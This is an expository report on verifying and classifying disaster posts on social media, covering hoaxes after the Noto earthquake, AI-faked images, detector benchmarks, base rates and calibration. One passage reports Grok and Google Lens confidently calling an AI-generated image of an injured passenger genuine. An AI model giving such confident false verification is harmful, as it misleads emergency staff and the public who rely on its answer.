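A text classifier usually can't tell a true report from a false one by the words alone, because a well-written hoax can describe a disaster in the same literal language as a true report. More capable language models don't remove the problem, since the sentence "my family is under a collapsed house" doesn't show whether the house has collapsed. Verifying the report requires someone to check the scene or find evidence outside the post.

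### Hoaxes that a perfect classifier would flag

An earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula in central Japan on 1 January 2024. At around 7 p.m., a 25-year-old man near Tokyo began posting on X that his family was trapped under a collapsed house. The Japan Times (2024) reports that he posted about a dozen such messages and copied an address in the city of Wajima from a map on his phone. Somebody living outside the region saw the posts and alerted the city government. Police went to the address and found no collapsed house and nobody injured. Police arrested the man in July 2024, and he said he had wanted a lot of responses.

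His posts gave a place, a need and the people who needed help, so they would probably also have passed a filter for actionable reports. Such a filter would rank them above a real plea that gave no address.

In 2024 and 2025 the Japanese government interviewed 57 local governments, companies, hospitals and other organisations about the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake. According to *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025), false posts in some of the worst-hit areas led people to ask the authorities for help, and the rescue teams sent out found nobody to rescue.

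In the second case, a magnitude 3.3 tremor shook Lancashire in north-west England on the night of 3 December 2025, and an image then circulated on social media that appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learnt of the image at 00:30 and suspended all services over the bridge, according to the fact-checking site Misbar (2025). The bridge was intact, but the line stayed closed for about an hour and a half while staff did safety inspections, and 32 passenger and freight services ran late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). Two weeks later the image's source was still unknown, although people suspected an AI tool, according to the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025).

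These are problems of verification, not of text classification. The person who reported the Wajima posts understood them correctly and still passed on a hoax. In Lancaster, verification arguably worked, because Network Rail treated the image as an unconfirmed report, checked it and reopened the line. A text classifier could not have helped there, because the false claim was in the picture.

Both hoaxes followed a real earthquake, which made them more plausible. Fakes also followed the genuine tsunami alerts sent to phones around the Pacific on 29 July 2025. Within minutes, people were sharing AI-generated videos of giant waves, and many got millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers responded (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*). A classifier trained to find posts about the event would be right to flag a post with one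 of these fake videos.

Other false posts aren't based on a real event. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), a fact-check from September, describes formulaic AI-made storm warnings. Each names one US state and its main cities, lists dangers such as flash flooding and downed trees, and gives sensible safety advice. The posts never give a date, so they always look urgent. One map of Indiana showed what looked like a hurricane. The posts use many disaster words literally, but an agency could reject them by checking for a date and comparing them with the official forecast.

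### What people can judge from one post

If wording alone revealed hoaxes, careful readers could spot them. McCreadie, Macdonald and Ounis (2015), in *Crowdsourced Rumour Identification During Emergencies*, tested this on tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, in November 2014. They collected about 2 million tweets and kept those with at least one of 24 words that suggest a rumour, such as "hoax" and "misleading". Five paid workers then judged each of 1,000 tweets on its own.

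The workers agreed well with each other (kappa 0.76). A majority found disputed information in 66 tweets and unsubstantiated information in 48, but a majority never classed a tweet as misinformation. McCreadie and colleagues conclude that misinformation is very hard to identify from the text of one tweet.

The sample may also have contained few false claims, since people who write "hoax" are often denouncing one. The workers spent an average of nine seconds on each tweet, so they could hardly have looked anything up. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to recognise posts that sound uncertain or that somebody disputes, but those posts are not necessarily false. In one example from Ferguson, users disputed a claim that a car had driven through a group of protesters, and a reporter on the scene later confirmed the claim.

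### Checks on the address and on contradictions

The most useful measurements of checks on rescue requests come from D-SUMM, a system built by a Japanese research institute. It drew on 10% of all Japanese posts on X, extracted reports such as "fires are occurring" for each municipality, and marked a report as possibly false when another post contradicted it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024) gives the results for the first 24 hours after the Noto earthquake and compares them with the Kumamoto earthquake of 2016:

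| | Kumamoto, 2016 | Noto, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All disaster reports found | 19,095 | 16,739 |
| Reports asking for rescue | 573 | 1,091 |
| Rescue reports judged false | 1 | 104 |
| Share judged false | 0.2% | 9.5% |

Other posts contradicted 254 of the Noto rescue reports. The institute judged only 104 reports to be false, so at least 150 of the contradicted ones were not among them. A contradiction alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a plea for help, though it does justify a closer look.

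The institute found the 104 by looking for addresses that don't exist and claims that matched news reports about hoaxes, among other checks. The Wajima hoaxer used an address from a map, so his request would probably have passed the address check. Matching claims to news reports works only after somebody has exposed the hoax, and a crew may already have gone out by then. The institute did not visit the sites and warns that its estimates may be wrong. The white paper doesn't report how many false requests the checks missed or how many real ones they rejected.

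X reported a much larger number to the ministry, about 21,000 posts with false or misleading information related to rescue requests. The institute's 104 came from a 10% sample, which scales up to about 1,000 in the first day. X may have counted reposts or a longer period. Either way, an agency that relied on posts during this earthquake had to expect many false pleas.

### Who posted it, and from where

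An account's history can offer clues about whether its report is true. Yuya Shibuya, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, found that about 90% of the users who copied and reposted other people's messages about the Noto earthquake were probably not Japanese speakers. They seem to have wanted views. An account that has never posted in Japanese and suddenly reports a collapsed house in Wajima deserves some suspicion. But the hoaxer police arrested lived in Japan, and the white paper gives no figures on how well such clues separate real requests from false ones.

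A post can be true even if its author is far from the disaster. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021) examined more than 1,800 tweets that asked for rescue during Hurricane Harvey. Some people turned to Twitter because they had called 911 and got no help, or because they had no phone they could use. Others asked on behalf of somebody else. A rule that accepted only posts sent from the flooded area would reject a request from a daughter in another state who gives her father's address.

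A post's wording is only weak evidence of where its writer is, because anyone can copy the phrases that Morstatter and colleagues found typical of people inside an affected area.

### How a post spreads

Replies to false claims might differ from replies to true ones. Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, tested whether a model could predict from the first 15 replies if a rumour was true. They used 563 discussion threads about six breaking news events, 414 about claims that proved true and 149 about false ones. An LLM labelled each reply for features such as its emotion and whether it supported the claim, and a simple model learnt from those labels. Each test used events absent from the training data.

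The result was an AUROC of 0.538. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen post from one class scores higher than a randomly chosen post from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the LLM's judgment of whether each reply was factually accurate raised the AUROC only to 0.562, so the replies were almost useless for judging truth. They also arrived late, with a median wait of 29 minutes for the 15th reply. The study left out threads with fewer than 15 replies, and a real plea from someone with few followers may never get that many.

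Early spread is slightly more useful for predicting which posts will grow. A model given only the number of retweets in the first 30 minutes explained 31% of the variation in later growth on new claims. Adding the timing and shape of the spread raised this to 32%, but the margin of error for the improvement includes zero. A newsroom could use such a forecast to decide which rumour to check first, but not to judge whether it is true.

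Gupta and colleagues also tested a method that searches for written evidence about a claim, using 229 claims about COVID-19 and a library of 347 scientific documents. For 74% of the claims, the top five results included a relevant document. An agency checking a report that a house collapsed 20 minutes ago has no such library to search.

### Images, sensors and witnesses

Journalists use reverse image searches to look for earlier copies of a picture. This exposes old photographs presented as new, but it doesn't help much with a freshly generated image, because no earlier copy exists.

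AI tools can wrongly identify a fake picture as real. After a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, the chatbot Grok told users that an AI-generated image of an injured passenger "appears to be a genuine photo", and the AI summary in Google Lens described the same image as a still from a BBC news report (Full Fact, *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews*, 2025). These two answers don't give an error rate, and both came from general tools not built to detect fakes, but they show that an emergency desk can't rely on a confident answer from such a tool to verify an image.

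Sensors and cameras provide stronger evidence where they exist. Lord Hendy, the British rail minister, told Parliament that when Network Rail receives an unconfirmed report, some staff slow or stop trains and travel to the site while others compare the report with CCTV, train drivers' accounts, and data from monitoring equipment on the structure (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). He gave no figures on the speed or accuracy of these checks. Most responders lack such equipment; few houses in Wajima, for example, are monitored by a camera or strain gauge.

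Regional measurements are easier to get but are weaker evidence. The plausibility check by Douglas and colleagues, which uses official impact estimates, would probably have accepted the Wajima posts, because the earthquake had destroyed houses nearby. The check is better at catching claims of severe damage from places where the ground barely shook.

The other common source of evidence is a second witness. How much a second post adds depends on whether its author saw anything, which a standard rule of probability makes clear:

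new odds that a report is true = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true / chance of the evidence if false)

The institute judged 104 of the Noto rescue reports false. If the other 987 are counted as real, the starting odds that a request was real were about 9.5 to 1. If 20% of real requests but only 2% of hoaxes attract an independent second report, then a second account reporting the same collapsed house raises those odds tenfold, to about 95 to 1. If people repeat hoaxes as often as real requests, the second post doesn't change the odds.

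Ryall reported in the *South China Morning Post* that well-meaning users passed on false calls for rescue after the Noto earthquake, which made the calls look more legitimate. Removing near-copies helps to prevent an agency from counting one claim many times, but it misses messages that users have reworded.

The same rule shows why an agency shouldn't reject a request for help just because nobody else has confirmed it. With the figures above, a real request has an 80% chance of going unconfirmed and a hoax has a 98% chance, so the lack of a second report lowers the odds that the request is real only from 9.5 to 1 to about 7.8 to 1. It is even weaker evidence when the network is down. About half of the organisations that the Japanese government interviewed had suffered network damage, and the people closest to the worst destruction may be the least able to post.

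### Can software recognise AI-written disaster posts?

An LLM can now write hundreds of false pleas in minutes. If software could recognise LLM-written text, an agency could at least filter out those pleas. *CrisisFake*, published in September 2026, tested existing detectors and found them close to useless on short disaster posts.

The researchers took 3,000 human-written posts about nine disasters from CrisisBench and made four versions of each:

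- the original post
- the same post after an LLM had corrected only its spelling and grammar
- a new post that an LLM wrote from a list of the facts in the original
- the LLM's post with a short expression of fear, sadness, anger or hope added

Half of the resulting 12,000 texts are human and half come from an LLM. For one original about an earthquake in the Philippines, the list of facts contained the event type, the country, the magnitude and 82 deaths. From this, the LLM wrote "82 killed in Philippines by 7.2-magnitude earthquake." A sentence that short has little room for a recognisable style. In 7% of the sets, the LLM's post was identical to the corrected human one, so no detector could separate them.

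The researchers tested four kinds of detector. OSM-Det is a classifier trained on social media posts. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that machine-written text is more predictable. The fourth kind is an LLM that simply answers whether a person or an AI wrote the post. The researchers set each detector's threshold on posts from other disasters, so that it would wrongly flag at most 5% of human posts there. The table shows selected results:

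| Detector | AUROC | AI posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det, as released | 0.521 | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with Gemma | 0.517 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Binoculars with Falcon | 0.492 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma as judge | 0.517 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen as judge | 0.402 | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| OSM-Det with a new final layer trained on disaster posts | 0.817 | 28.1% | 1.7% |

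Apart from OSM-Det, no ready-made detector caught more than 3.6% of the AI posts. The one that caught 3.6%, Qwen acting as a judge, flagged a larger share of the human posts. Its AUROC of 0.402 means it tended to rate human posts as more machine-like than AI posts, even though a Qwen model had written the AI posts. Looser thresholds didn't help. With a threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error, Llama as judge caught 99.7% of the AI posts but also flagged 99.8% of the human ones.

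The retrained OSM-Det looks much better. None of the test disasters appeared in its training data, so it had not simply memorised events. The researchers then checked whether it had learnt patterns that came from how they built the dataset.

The researchers trained a second classifier without any words, using only seven surface features, such as post length and whether the post contained a hashtag, a link or a long dash. On original human posts and plain AI posts, it reached an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.733 for the retrained OSM-Det. The most useful feature was a stray "RT", the old sign for a retweet. It appeared in 10.8% of the AI posts and in none of the human ones, because the researchers had deleted user names that the LLM had invented but left the "RT" behind. Mentions of other users appeared in 43% of the original posts but only 6% of the AI posts, and the emotional versions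 often had a long dash where the LLM had added a phrase.

When the researchers removed these markers from all the posts and trained again, OSM-Det's AUROC on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594. About 60% of its advantage over guessing had come from the markers. They were a shortcut, like the search words in the Kaggle data. The usual precaution of training and testing on different disasters doesn't catch this shortcut, because the markers appear in posts from every disaster.

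These results are limited because one small LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote all the AI posts, and the human posts date from 2012 to 2017. Other generators could leave clearer or fainter traces. Removing hashtags and mentions may also have removed some real differences between the human and AI posts, so 0.594 could be a little too low. Even so, a high score on an AI-text benchmark proves little until someone has tested how well a classifier does using only surface features.

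Even a perfect detector of AI-written posts would not show whether a report is true, because the AI posts in this dataset repeat facts from human posts and are as accurate as their sources. The man who posted about Wajima could have written his post without AI. An agency that discarded AI-written posts could also lose a real plea for help that a flood victim had translated into English with an LLM. *CrisisFake* recommends using such detectors as one uncertain signal at most, never to filter out posts on their own.

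### What emergency managers reported in 2026

In 2026, emergency managers in the United States described rumours as a routine part of disaster work. Bittle (2026), in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, reports that false claims spread faster than managers can answer them and that this slows relief. Bittle blames several changes, including weaker fact-checking by social media companies, staff cuts at government agencies and generative AI. Amber Silver, who studies disaster communication at the University at Albany, told Bittle that victims need facts urgently and have almost no way to get reliable ones.

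Many of these rumours are about a disaster's cause or the government's response, rather than damage. After the 2023 Maui wildfires, people claimed that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon, or that the federal emergency agency would seize the homes of anyone who applied for aid. According to X, about 100,000 posts called the Noto earthquake artificial, compared with the 21,000 about rescue. A disaster-report classifier is a poor tool for finding such rumours, because it may correctly reject "they will take your house if you apply" as not being a disaster report, even though an emergency manager would want to know that people were sharing it.

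*After the Flood Came the Lies* (Long, 2026) reports that conspiracy theories on social media hampered relief in North Carolina after Hurricane Helene hit in September 2024, and that officials there feel better prepared two years later. There was little spare capacity for checking posts. In Rutherford County, the director of public transport took over the emergency centre's phones, press enquiries and public messages on the first morning, while 911 operators received more than 500 missing-person requests within hours.

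In November 2026, emergency managers in Fannin County warned that AI-generated misinformation was complicating flood recovery, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery* (2026). Such warnings show what officials worry about, but nobody has measured how often AI-generated posts misdirect a response.

Agencies can't count on platforms to mark false posts. The security association ASIS International describes a study of 300 false or misleading posts about extreme weather, which found that platforms had failed to add fact-checking labels. After the Noto earthquake, volunteers wrote many corrections through Community Notes, the system that lets X users add context to a post, but a note helps responders only if it appears before a crew leaves.

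Phone calls are also becoming a less reliable way to check a post. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that hoax callers increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects, and that the calls are remarkably believable. A dispatcher who doubts a post can phone its author, but a convincing voice is no longer strong evidence that the emergency is real.

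## How many alerts are wrong when real reports are rare?

Most of a classifier's alerts can be wrong even if it scores well on tests and nobody posts a hoax. Real reports make up a large share of test collections such as the Kaggle data, but a very small share of a live stream. With so many ordinary posts, even a modest error rate on them can produce far more false alerts than correct ones.

### One classifier, two streams

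Suppose a classifier catches 80% of real reports (a recall of 0.80) and wrongly flags 10% of other posts. The table shows its results on test data where 40% of posts are real reports, close to the share in the Kaggle data, and on a stream where 0.5% are.

| | Test data | Live stream |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Real reports | 400 | 500 |
| Real reports flagged | 320 | 400 |
| Other posts flagged | 60 | 9,950 |
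| Precision | 84% | 4% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 90% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, and only the mix of posts differs. Its accuracy is slightly higher on the live stream, where nearly all the posts are ordinary. One person would need about 26 hours to read the 10,350 alerts at nine seconds each, the pace of the paid workers who judged the Ferguson tweets.

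For any base rate π, recall *r* and share *f* of other posts wrongly flagged,

precision = r × π / (r × π + f × (1 − π))

When π is small, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate *f*. In the live stream, perfect recall would raise precision only from 3.9% to 4.8%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 7.4%. For half of the alerts to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one in 250 ordinary posts.

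### How rare are real reports in practice?

The stream of 100,000 posts is hypothetical. Measurements suggest that its base rate of 0.5% is about right for posts about crises of any kind, but much too high for reports of one particular event.

Kersten, Bongard and Klan, in *Combining Supervised and Unsupervised Learning to Detect and Semantically Aggregate Crisis-Related Twitter Content* (2021), ran a classifier on days from a 2012 Twitter stream that averaged about 2.1 million tweets a day. Human labelers linked 184 tweets from 24 October, or about one in 11,000, to a hospital fire in Taiwan, an explosion in Khartoum or a fatal shark attack in California. The classifier flagged 51,837 tweets from that day, including only 20 of the 184.

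The labels cover only some of the relevant tweets, so an alert on an unlabelled tweet was not necessarily wrong. Kersten and colleagues also inspected groups of similar tweets with at least one flagged tweet but no labelled ones. On three days, the average purity of these groups, roughly the share of their tweets that belonged to a crisis, was between 16% and 34%. If those averages hold for the tweets as a whole, between 0.3% and 1% of the stream concerned some crisis. The highest figure was for 2 November, just after Hurricane Sandy.

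Wiegmann and colleagues ran their models on 500,000 random tweets from periods without a major disaster. Their best specialised models flagged 3.8% of these on average, or 19,000 tweets. The same models found 84% of related tweets. If there were one related tweet per 10,000 unrelated ones, which Wiegmann and colleagues consider a common ratio, an agency would get about 450 false alarms for each real report it found. Some of the 19,000 may have been genuine reports of small fires or accidents, since nobody labelled the random tweets individually.

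Filtering posts by keyword before classifying them raises the base rate. The standard list of disaster words that Wiegmann and colleagues tested matched 45% of the disaster tweets and 1.9% of the ordinary ones. In the illustrative stream, it would keep about 226 of the 500 real reports and 1,890 other posts, which raises the base rate to 11% but loses more than half of the real reports. The remaining posts are also harder to classify because they all contain a disaster word, so the classifier would probably flag more than 10% of the ordinary ones.

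Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff report a similar figure in *Incident Streams 2020*. About 10% of the tweets in NIST's emergency-tweet track contained actionable, high-priority information, even after filtering for a known event.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A classifier trained on data with 40% real reports produces scores that suit such data. An operator can correct them for a rarer event by converting each score to odds and multiplying:

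corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of a real report in the stream / odds in the training data)

A score of 0.90 means odds of 0.90/0.10, or 9 to 1. The odds of a real report are 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 in the training data and 0.005/0.995 = 0.00503 in the stream. Dividing the second by the first gives a multiplier of 0.0075. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.0075 = 0.068, so the probability that the post is a real report is 0.068/1.068, or about 0.06.

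| Classifier's score | Probability in the stream |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.7% |
| 0.90 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.999 | 88% |

The same score corresponds to a different probability during a disaster. If 5% of posts during a flood were real reports, a post with the score of 0.90 would have about a 42% chance of being a real report.

The correction assumes that only the proportion of real reports has changed, and that real reports and other posts each read much as they did in the training data. Domain shift breaks that assumption. The operator also has to estimate the base rate, which takes a lot of labelling. A random sample of 1,000 posts from the illustrative stream would contain about five real reports, but could easily contain two or nine by chance.

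Multiplying by a constant lowers all the scores but keeps them in the same order, so the classifier gets no better at telling posts apart. But the operator now has a probability to weigh against the harm a mistake would do.

### Where to set the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a post is a real report. If the agency flags the post, it pays the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*. If it rejects the post, it pays the cost of a missed report with probability *p*. Flagging is cheaper on average when

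(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(missed report)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(missed report))

If a missed report is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability threshold for an alert is 1/51, or about 0.02. For posts at that threshold, the agency accepts 50 false alarms to find one more real report.

The 0.02 threshold applies to the corrected probability. In the illustrative stream, that corresponds to an original score of about 0.73, so the agency should raise its threshold from the usual 0.5 to about 0.73. An operator who applied the 0.02 threshold to the original scores would flag posts whose chance of being real is as low as one in 6,500.

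We can use the same weights to judge whether a classifier with a precision of 4% is worth running. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed report as 50, its 9,950 false alarms and 100 missed reports add up to 14,950. Ignoring social media would miss all 500 reports, which adds up to 25,000, so running the classifier is better. If a missed report counts as only 20, the totals are 11,950 for the classifier and 10,000 for ignoring the posts, so ignoring them is better. The totals are equal when a missed report counts about 25 times as much as a false alarm.

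The rule gives the thousandth false alarm of the day the same weight as the first, but a team that can read only a few hundred posts will run out of time long before it has read every post above the threshold.

### How well calibrated are BERT-type models?

The cost rule also assumes that the classifier is well calibrated, so that about 2% of the posts it gives a probability of 0.02 are real. If it gives a group of posts a probability of 0.005 when 4% of them are real, the rule would reject them all, although each was worth an alert. *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction* (2021) points out that even an accurate model can be badly calibrated if its confidence is consistently too high or too low.

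Ativo and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.11 to 0.17 for BERTweet. There is little other evidence on the calibration of BERT-type models on disaster text, and it is not very encouraging. *Extracting Victim Counts from Text* (2023) fine-tuned models based on T5, another Google language model, to find the numbers of dead and injured in reports. The versions that worked as classifiers had calibration errors above 0.19, and above 0.3 for injuries on two of the collections. One of them was clearly overconfident when its confidence was above 0.8. No one appears to have published a similar measurement for a BERT model fine-tuned on the Kaggle data.

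Expected calibration error, the usual measure, is also a poor guide to a threshold of 0.02. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) uses ten confidence bins, as earlier work did. A 0.02 probability of a disaster is a 0.98 confidence in "not a disaster", so it shares a bin with every answer whose confidence is between 0.9 and 1. If the model is right 93% of the time in that bin instead of 98%, the calibration error rises by at most 0.05, but the share of real reports among the posts the agency rejects rises from 2% to 7%.

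Other measures deal with parts of this problem. *Calibration Error Estimation Using Fuzzy Binning* (2023) notes that the usual measure is biased towards high-probability bins, and lets a score count partly in more than one bin. *UATTA-EB* (2023), which combines several BERT models to classify posts about mental illness, adds the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any single bin, and the Brier score:

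Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a real report and 0 for an ordinary post. An ordinary post with a score of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum of squared errors, and one with a score of 0.02 adds 0.0004.

An operator can recalibrate a model after training, without changing its weights. A common method takes the logarithm of the odds and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on labelled posts that the model has not trained on:

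corrected log-odds = a × log-odds of the score + b

A value of *a* below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence. The number *b* shifts all the scores together, so it can also correct for the base rate. In the illustrative stream, that correction is *a* = 1 and *b* = −4.9. Recalibration substantially reduced the errors in the study of victim counts. The labelled posts should come from the stream that the agency will screen, and enough of them should score close to the threshold. If only 2% of posts are real reports, 500 labelled posts would contain about ten.

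### When many people report the same event

An agency that wants to know whether an earthquake has happened can judge many posts together instead of deciding on each one separately. Thousands of people may write about the same tremor within minutes, and their posts together are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, in *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (2010), built a warning system for Japan on this principle. Every three seconds it searched for tweets containing "earthquake" or "shaking". A classifier then judged whether each writer was reporting a tremor as it happened, as opposed to attending an earthquake conference or remembering yesterday's quake. About 35% of the tweets it accepted were wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all *n* accepted tweets are wrong is

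0.35ⁿ

The probability that there is no earthquake is 35% after one tweet, 12% after two, 4% after three and 0.5% after five. The system sent an alert when the probability of an earthquake passed 95%, which took three tweets.

Sakaki and colleagues checked the assumption of independence by looking for users who posted about an event soon after somebody they followed had done so. They found very little of this for earthquakes and typhoons, but a lot for the release of a Nintendo game.

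Another weakness of the formula is that its 35% is the share of accepted tweets that are wrong, which depends on the base rate. On a day without an earthquake, every accepted tweet is wrong. The method still works because tweets that merely mention earthquakes arrive slowly through the day, while reports of a real one arrive close together.

Over two months in 2009, the system detected 24 of the 25 earthquakes that measured 3 or more on Japan's intensity scale, which is strong enough for most people indoors to feel. It sent most of its email alerts within a minute, while official announcements took six minutes on average to reach television. The published results include the number of earthquakes detected but not the number of false alerts.

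The US Geological Survey (USGS) did count false alerts, using a detector with no text classifier at all. As Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011), in *Twitter earthquake detection*, explain, it collects tweets containing "earthquake" or its equivalent in several other languages and drops those with links, retweet marks or user names, which mostly come from people discussing the news. It then computes

C = recent rate / (m × background rate + b)

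The recent rate is the number of tweets in the last minute, and the background rate is the average number per minute over the hour before that. The detector triggers when C exceeds 1. With *m* = 4 and *b* = 10, it triggers above 10 tweets a minute if the background rate is zero, and above 30 if the background rate is five.

| Setting | Confirmed earthquakes | Possible earthquakes | False triggers |
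|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (m = 2, b = 5) | 61 | 10 | 75 |
| Moderate (m = 4, b = 10) | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Conservative (m = 19, b = 9) | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The sensitive setting finds 13 more confirmed earthquakes than the moderate one and adds 73 false triggers. Earle and colleagues chose the settings using the same data they report results on, so the moderate result is probably a little better than it would be on new data. When the USGS later ran its detector live for more than two years, 9% of the detections were false.

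Both false triggers at the moderate setting came from California, one during an earthquake drill and the other when a space shuttle's sonic boom shook the area. In the second case, many people correctly tweeted that it was not an earthquake. Counting tweets filters out scattered errors but not errors that many posts share. A classifier that analyzed the tweets' wording might have prevented the second false trigger.

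The detector found only 48 of the 5,175 earthquakes in the agency's catalogue for the period, mostly because the others were too weak or too far from people for anyone to tweet about. According to Twitter, the USGS also treats a lack of tweets from a populated area as a sign that a sensor has raised a false alarm.

Neither kind of inference works for one family trapped in one house. Their post may be the only one, so it would never trigger a detector that needs ten tweets a minute, and the lack of other posts doesn't show whether it is real. The agency has to judge that post in isolation, and the low base rate makes that difficult.

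A sudden increase in posts also doesn't show that a subject matters to responders. Buscaldi and Hernández-Farias (2015), in *Sentiment Analysis on Microblogs for Natural Disasters Management*, searched 13,530 tweets about the 2014 Genoa floods for terms whose use suddenly increased. Only 16% of the trending hashtags and 10% of the trending phrases were on their list of items important for managing the disaster, compared with 66% of the place names.

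Grouping similar posts can also help find reports that a classifier misses. Kersten and colleagues kept a whole group if the classifier had flagged at least one tweet in it. This raised the number of labelled tweets found about the Taiwan hospital fire from 2 to 13 out of 25, and about the shark attack from 15 to 66 out of 96. It also raised the day's total of flagged tweets from 51,837 to 85,284, and probably raised the number of false alarms too. Requiring several flagged tweets in a group would flag fewer tweets, but it would discard every lone call for help.

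### Ranking posts and sending them to a person

An agency can sort posts by score and have staff read them starting with the highest, instead of flagging every post above a threshold. Correcting the scores for the base rate doesn't change the order, so the list is useful even when nobody knows the base rate.

Suppose that at a stricter setting the classifier in the example finds 40% of the real reports and flags 0.3% of the other posts. The 500 highest-scoring posts would then contain about 200 real reports. The staff would find half as many reports as with the original 10,350 alerts, but would read only about a twentieth as many posts. On a quiet day, however, the top 500 might contain no real reports, so the staff would still need a point at which to stop reading the ranked list.

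Multiplying the probability that each report is real by the harm of missing that kind of report also gives a better order than ranking by probability alone. For example, a 5% chance that a family is trapped may deserve attention before a 90% chance that a road is blocked.

*Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End* (Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, 2022) describes a similar task in NIST's track, where each system scores tweets from 0 to 1 for how quickly a responder should see them. The organisers convert the scores into four levels, with anything above 0.75 "critical", and compare them with the judgements of paid assessors. In the 2018 and 2019 rounds, the systems were fairly good at recognising news and sentiment but did poorly on requests for search and rescue, the posts that most need to be near the top.

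The scoring in those rounds didn't strictly test how well programs ranked tweets. It used the average squared difference from the assessors' ratings, and the average tweet was rated between "low" and "medium", so a program that gave every tweet that average rating would have had a fairly small error.

Screening in two steps can also reduce the reading. Kruspe and colleagues recommend a general filter first, followed by closer analysis suited to the user's needs. If a second classifier had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would cut the 10,350 alerts to 1,315, of which 320 would be real. Precision would rise from 4% to 24%, and recall would fall from 80% to 64%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because different classifiers often misclassify the same metaphors.

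People can then check the uncertain posts. Suppose that reading a post costs 1 unit, sending a crew to a false alarm costs 100 and missing a real report costs 5,000, and that the reader always judges correctly. Reading a post is worthwhile unless the expected cost of acting without reading it is below 1 unit. The agency could then reject a post unread if the probability that it is a real report is below 1/5,000, and send a crew without reading it if that probability is above 99%.

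In the illustrative stream, a post would need an original score above 0.9999 to pass that 99% mark, so almost nothing should go to a crew without a person reading it first. Every post with an original score above about 0.03 would be worth reading. Far more posts would qualify than the 10,350 that score above 0.5, so the team would again have to start with the most important ones. Real readers also make mistakes, especially with hoaxes, which further weakens the case for acting on a single reading.

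The readers' answers can also serve as new training labels, as the crowd's do in AIDR. But readers see only the posts that the software shows them, so their answers don't cover the real reports it confidently rejected. The agency can find these by reading a random sample of the rejected posts, but this is slow when reports are rare. In the example, the 89,650 rejected posts contain 100 real reports, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about one.

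## What do false alarms and missed reports cost emergency agencies?

The best-documented effect of a false alarm is the time someone spends dismissing it. A missed report can do much more harm, but agencies seldom learn about posts that their software rejected. Both effects depend on how much work an agency leaves to the software, which for most agencies is still very little.

### How agencies use social media today

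The National Incident Management System, the US federal framework for managing emergencies, directs public information officers to monitor social media, answer questions and pass requests for aid to the incident commander. McCreadie and Buntain (2023) write in *CrisisFACTS* that these officers have too few staff and inadequate tools for the job. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Media for Emergencies and Disasters* also lists receiving victims' requests for help and monitoring posts to follow a disaster as uses of social media.

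Emergency agencies' use of social media seems to have grown. *Barriers to Use of Social Media by Emergency Managers*, an older survey of more than 200 US county managers, found that only about half of agencies used social media at all. About a quarter of the agencies with a formal social media policy banned its use. *Software Innovations to Support the Use of Social Media by Emergency Managers* (2018), a survey with 477 responses, found that many county managers still did not use it. By 2022, most respondents to a survey by Purohit and colleagues worked at agencies that used it at least weekly, but that survey included Europeans, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the growth.

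Purohit and colleagues also asked managers what social media could contribute to an agency's picture of a disaster. Most saw very high value in three of the four uses listed: judging the disaster's extent, analysing its impact and learning what other agencies were doing. Fewer saw very high value in working out what victims need, perhaps because feeding and sheltering people is a specialised job. A classifier that finds pleas for help therefore serves the use that managers rated lowest.

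People do most of the sorting in routine work. Some agencies also use commercial analytics services such as Dataminr and Sprout Social, but the survey did not cover how often their alerts were right.

Volunteers also monitor social media for emergency services, often remotely, in virtual operations support teams (VOSTs). Portugal's team monitored fires and shared information during the 2022 fire season, and helped locate people asking for help after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, trained volunteers in Montgomery County, Maryland, gathered and checked posts, and the Qatar Computing Research Institute processed them with its own software.

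Classifiers have a smaller role. AIDR and D-SUMM have processed posts from particular disasters, and the US Geological Survey's earthquake detector doesn't use a text classifier.

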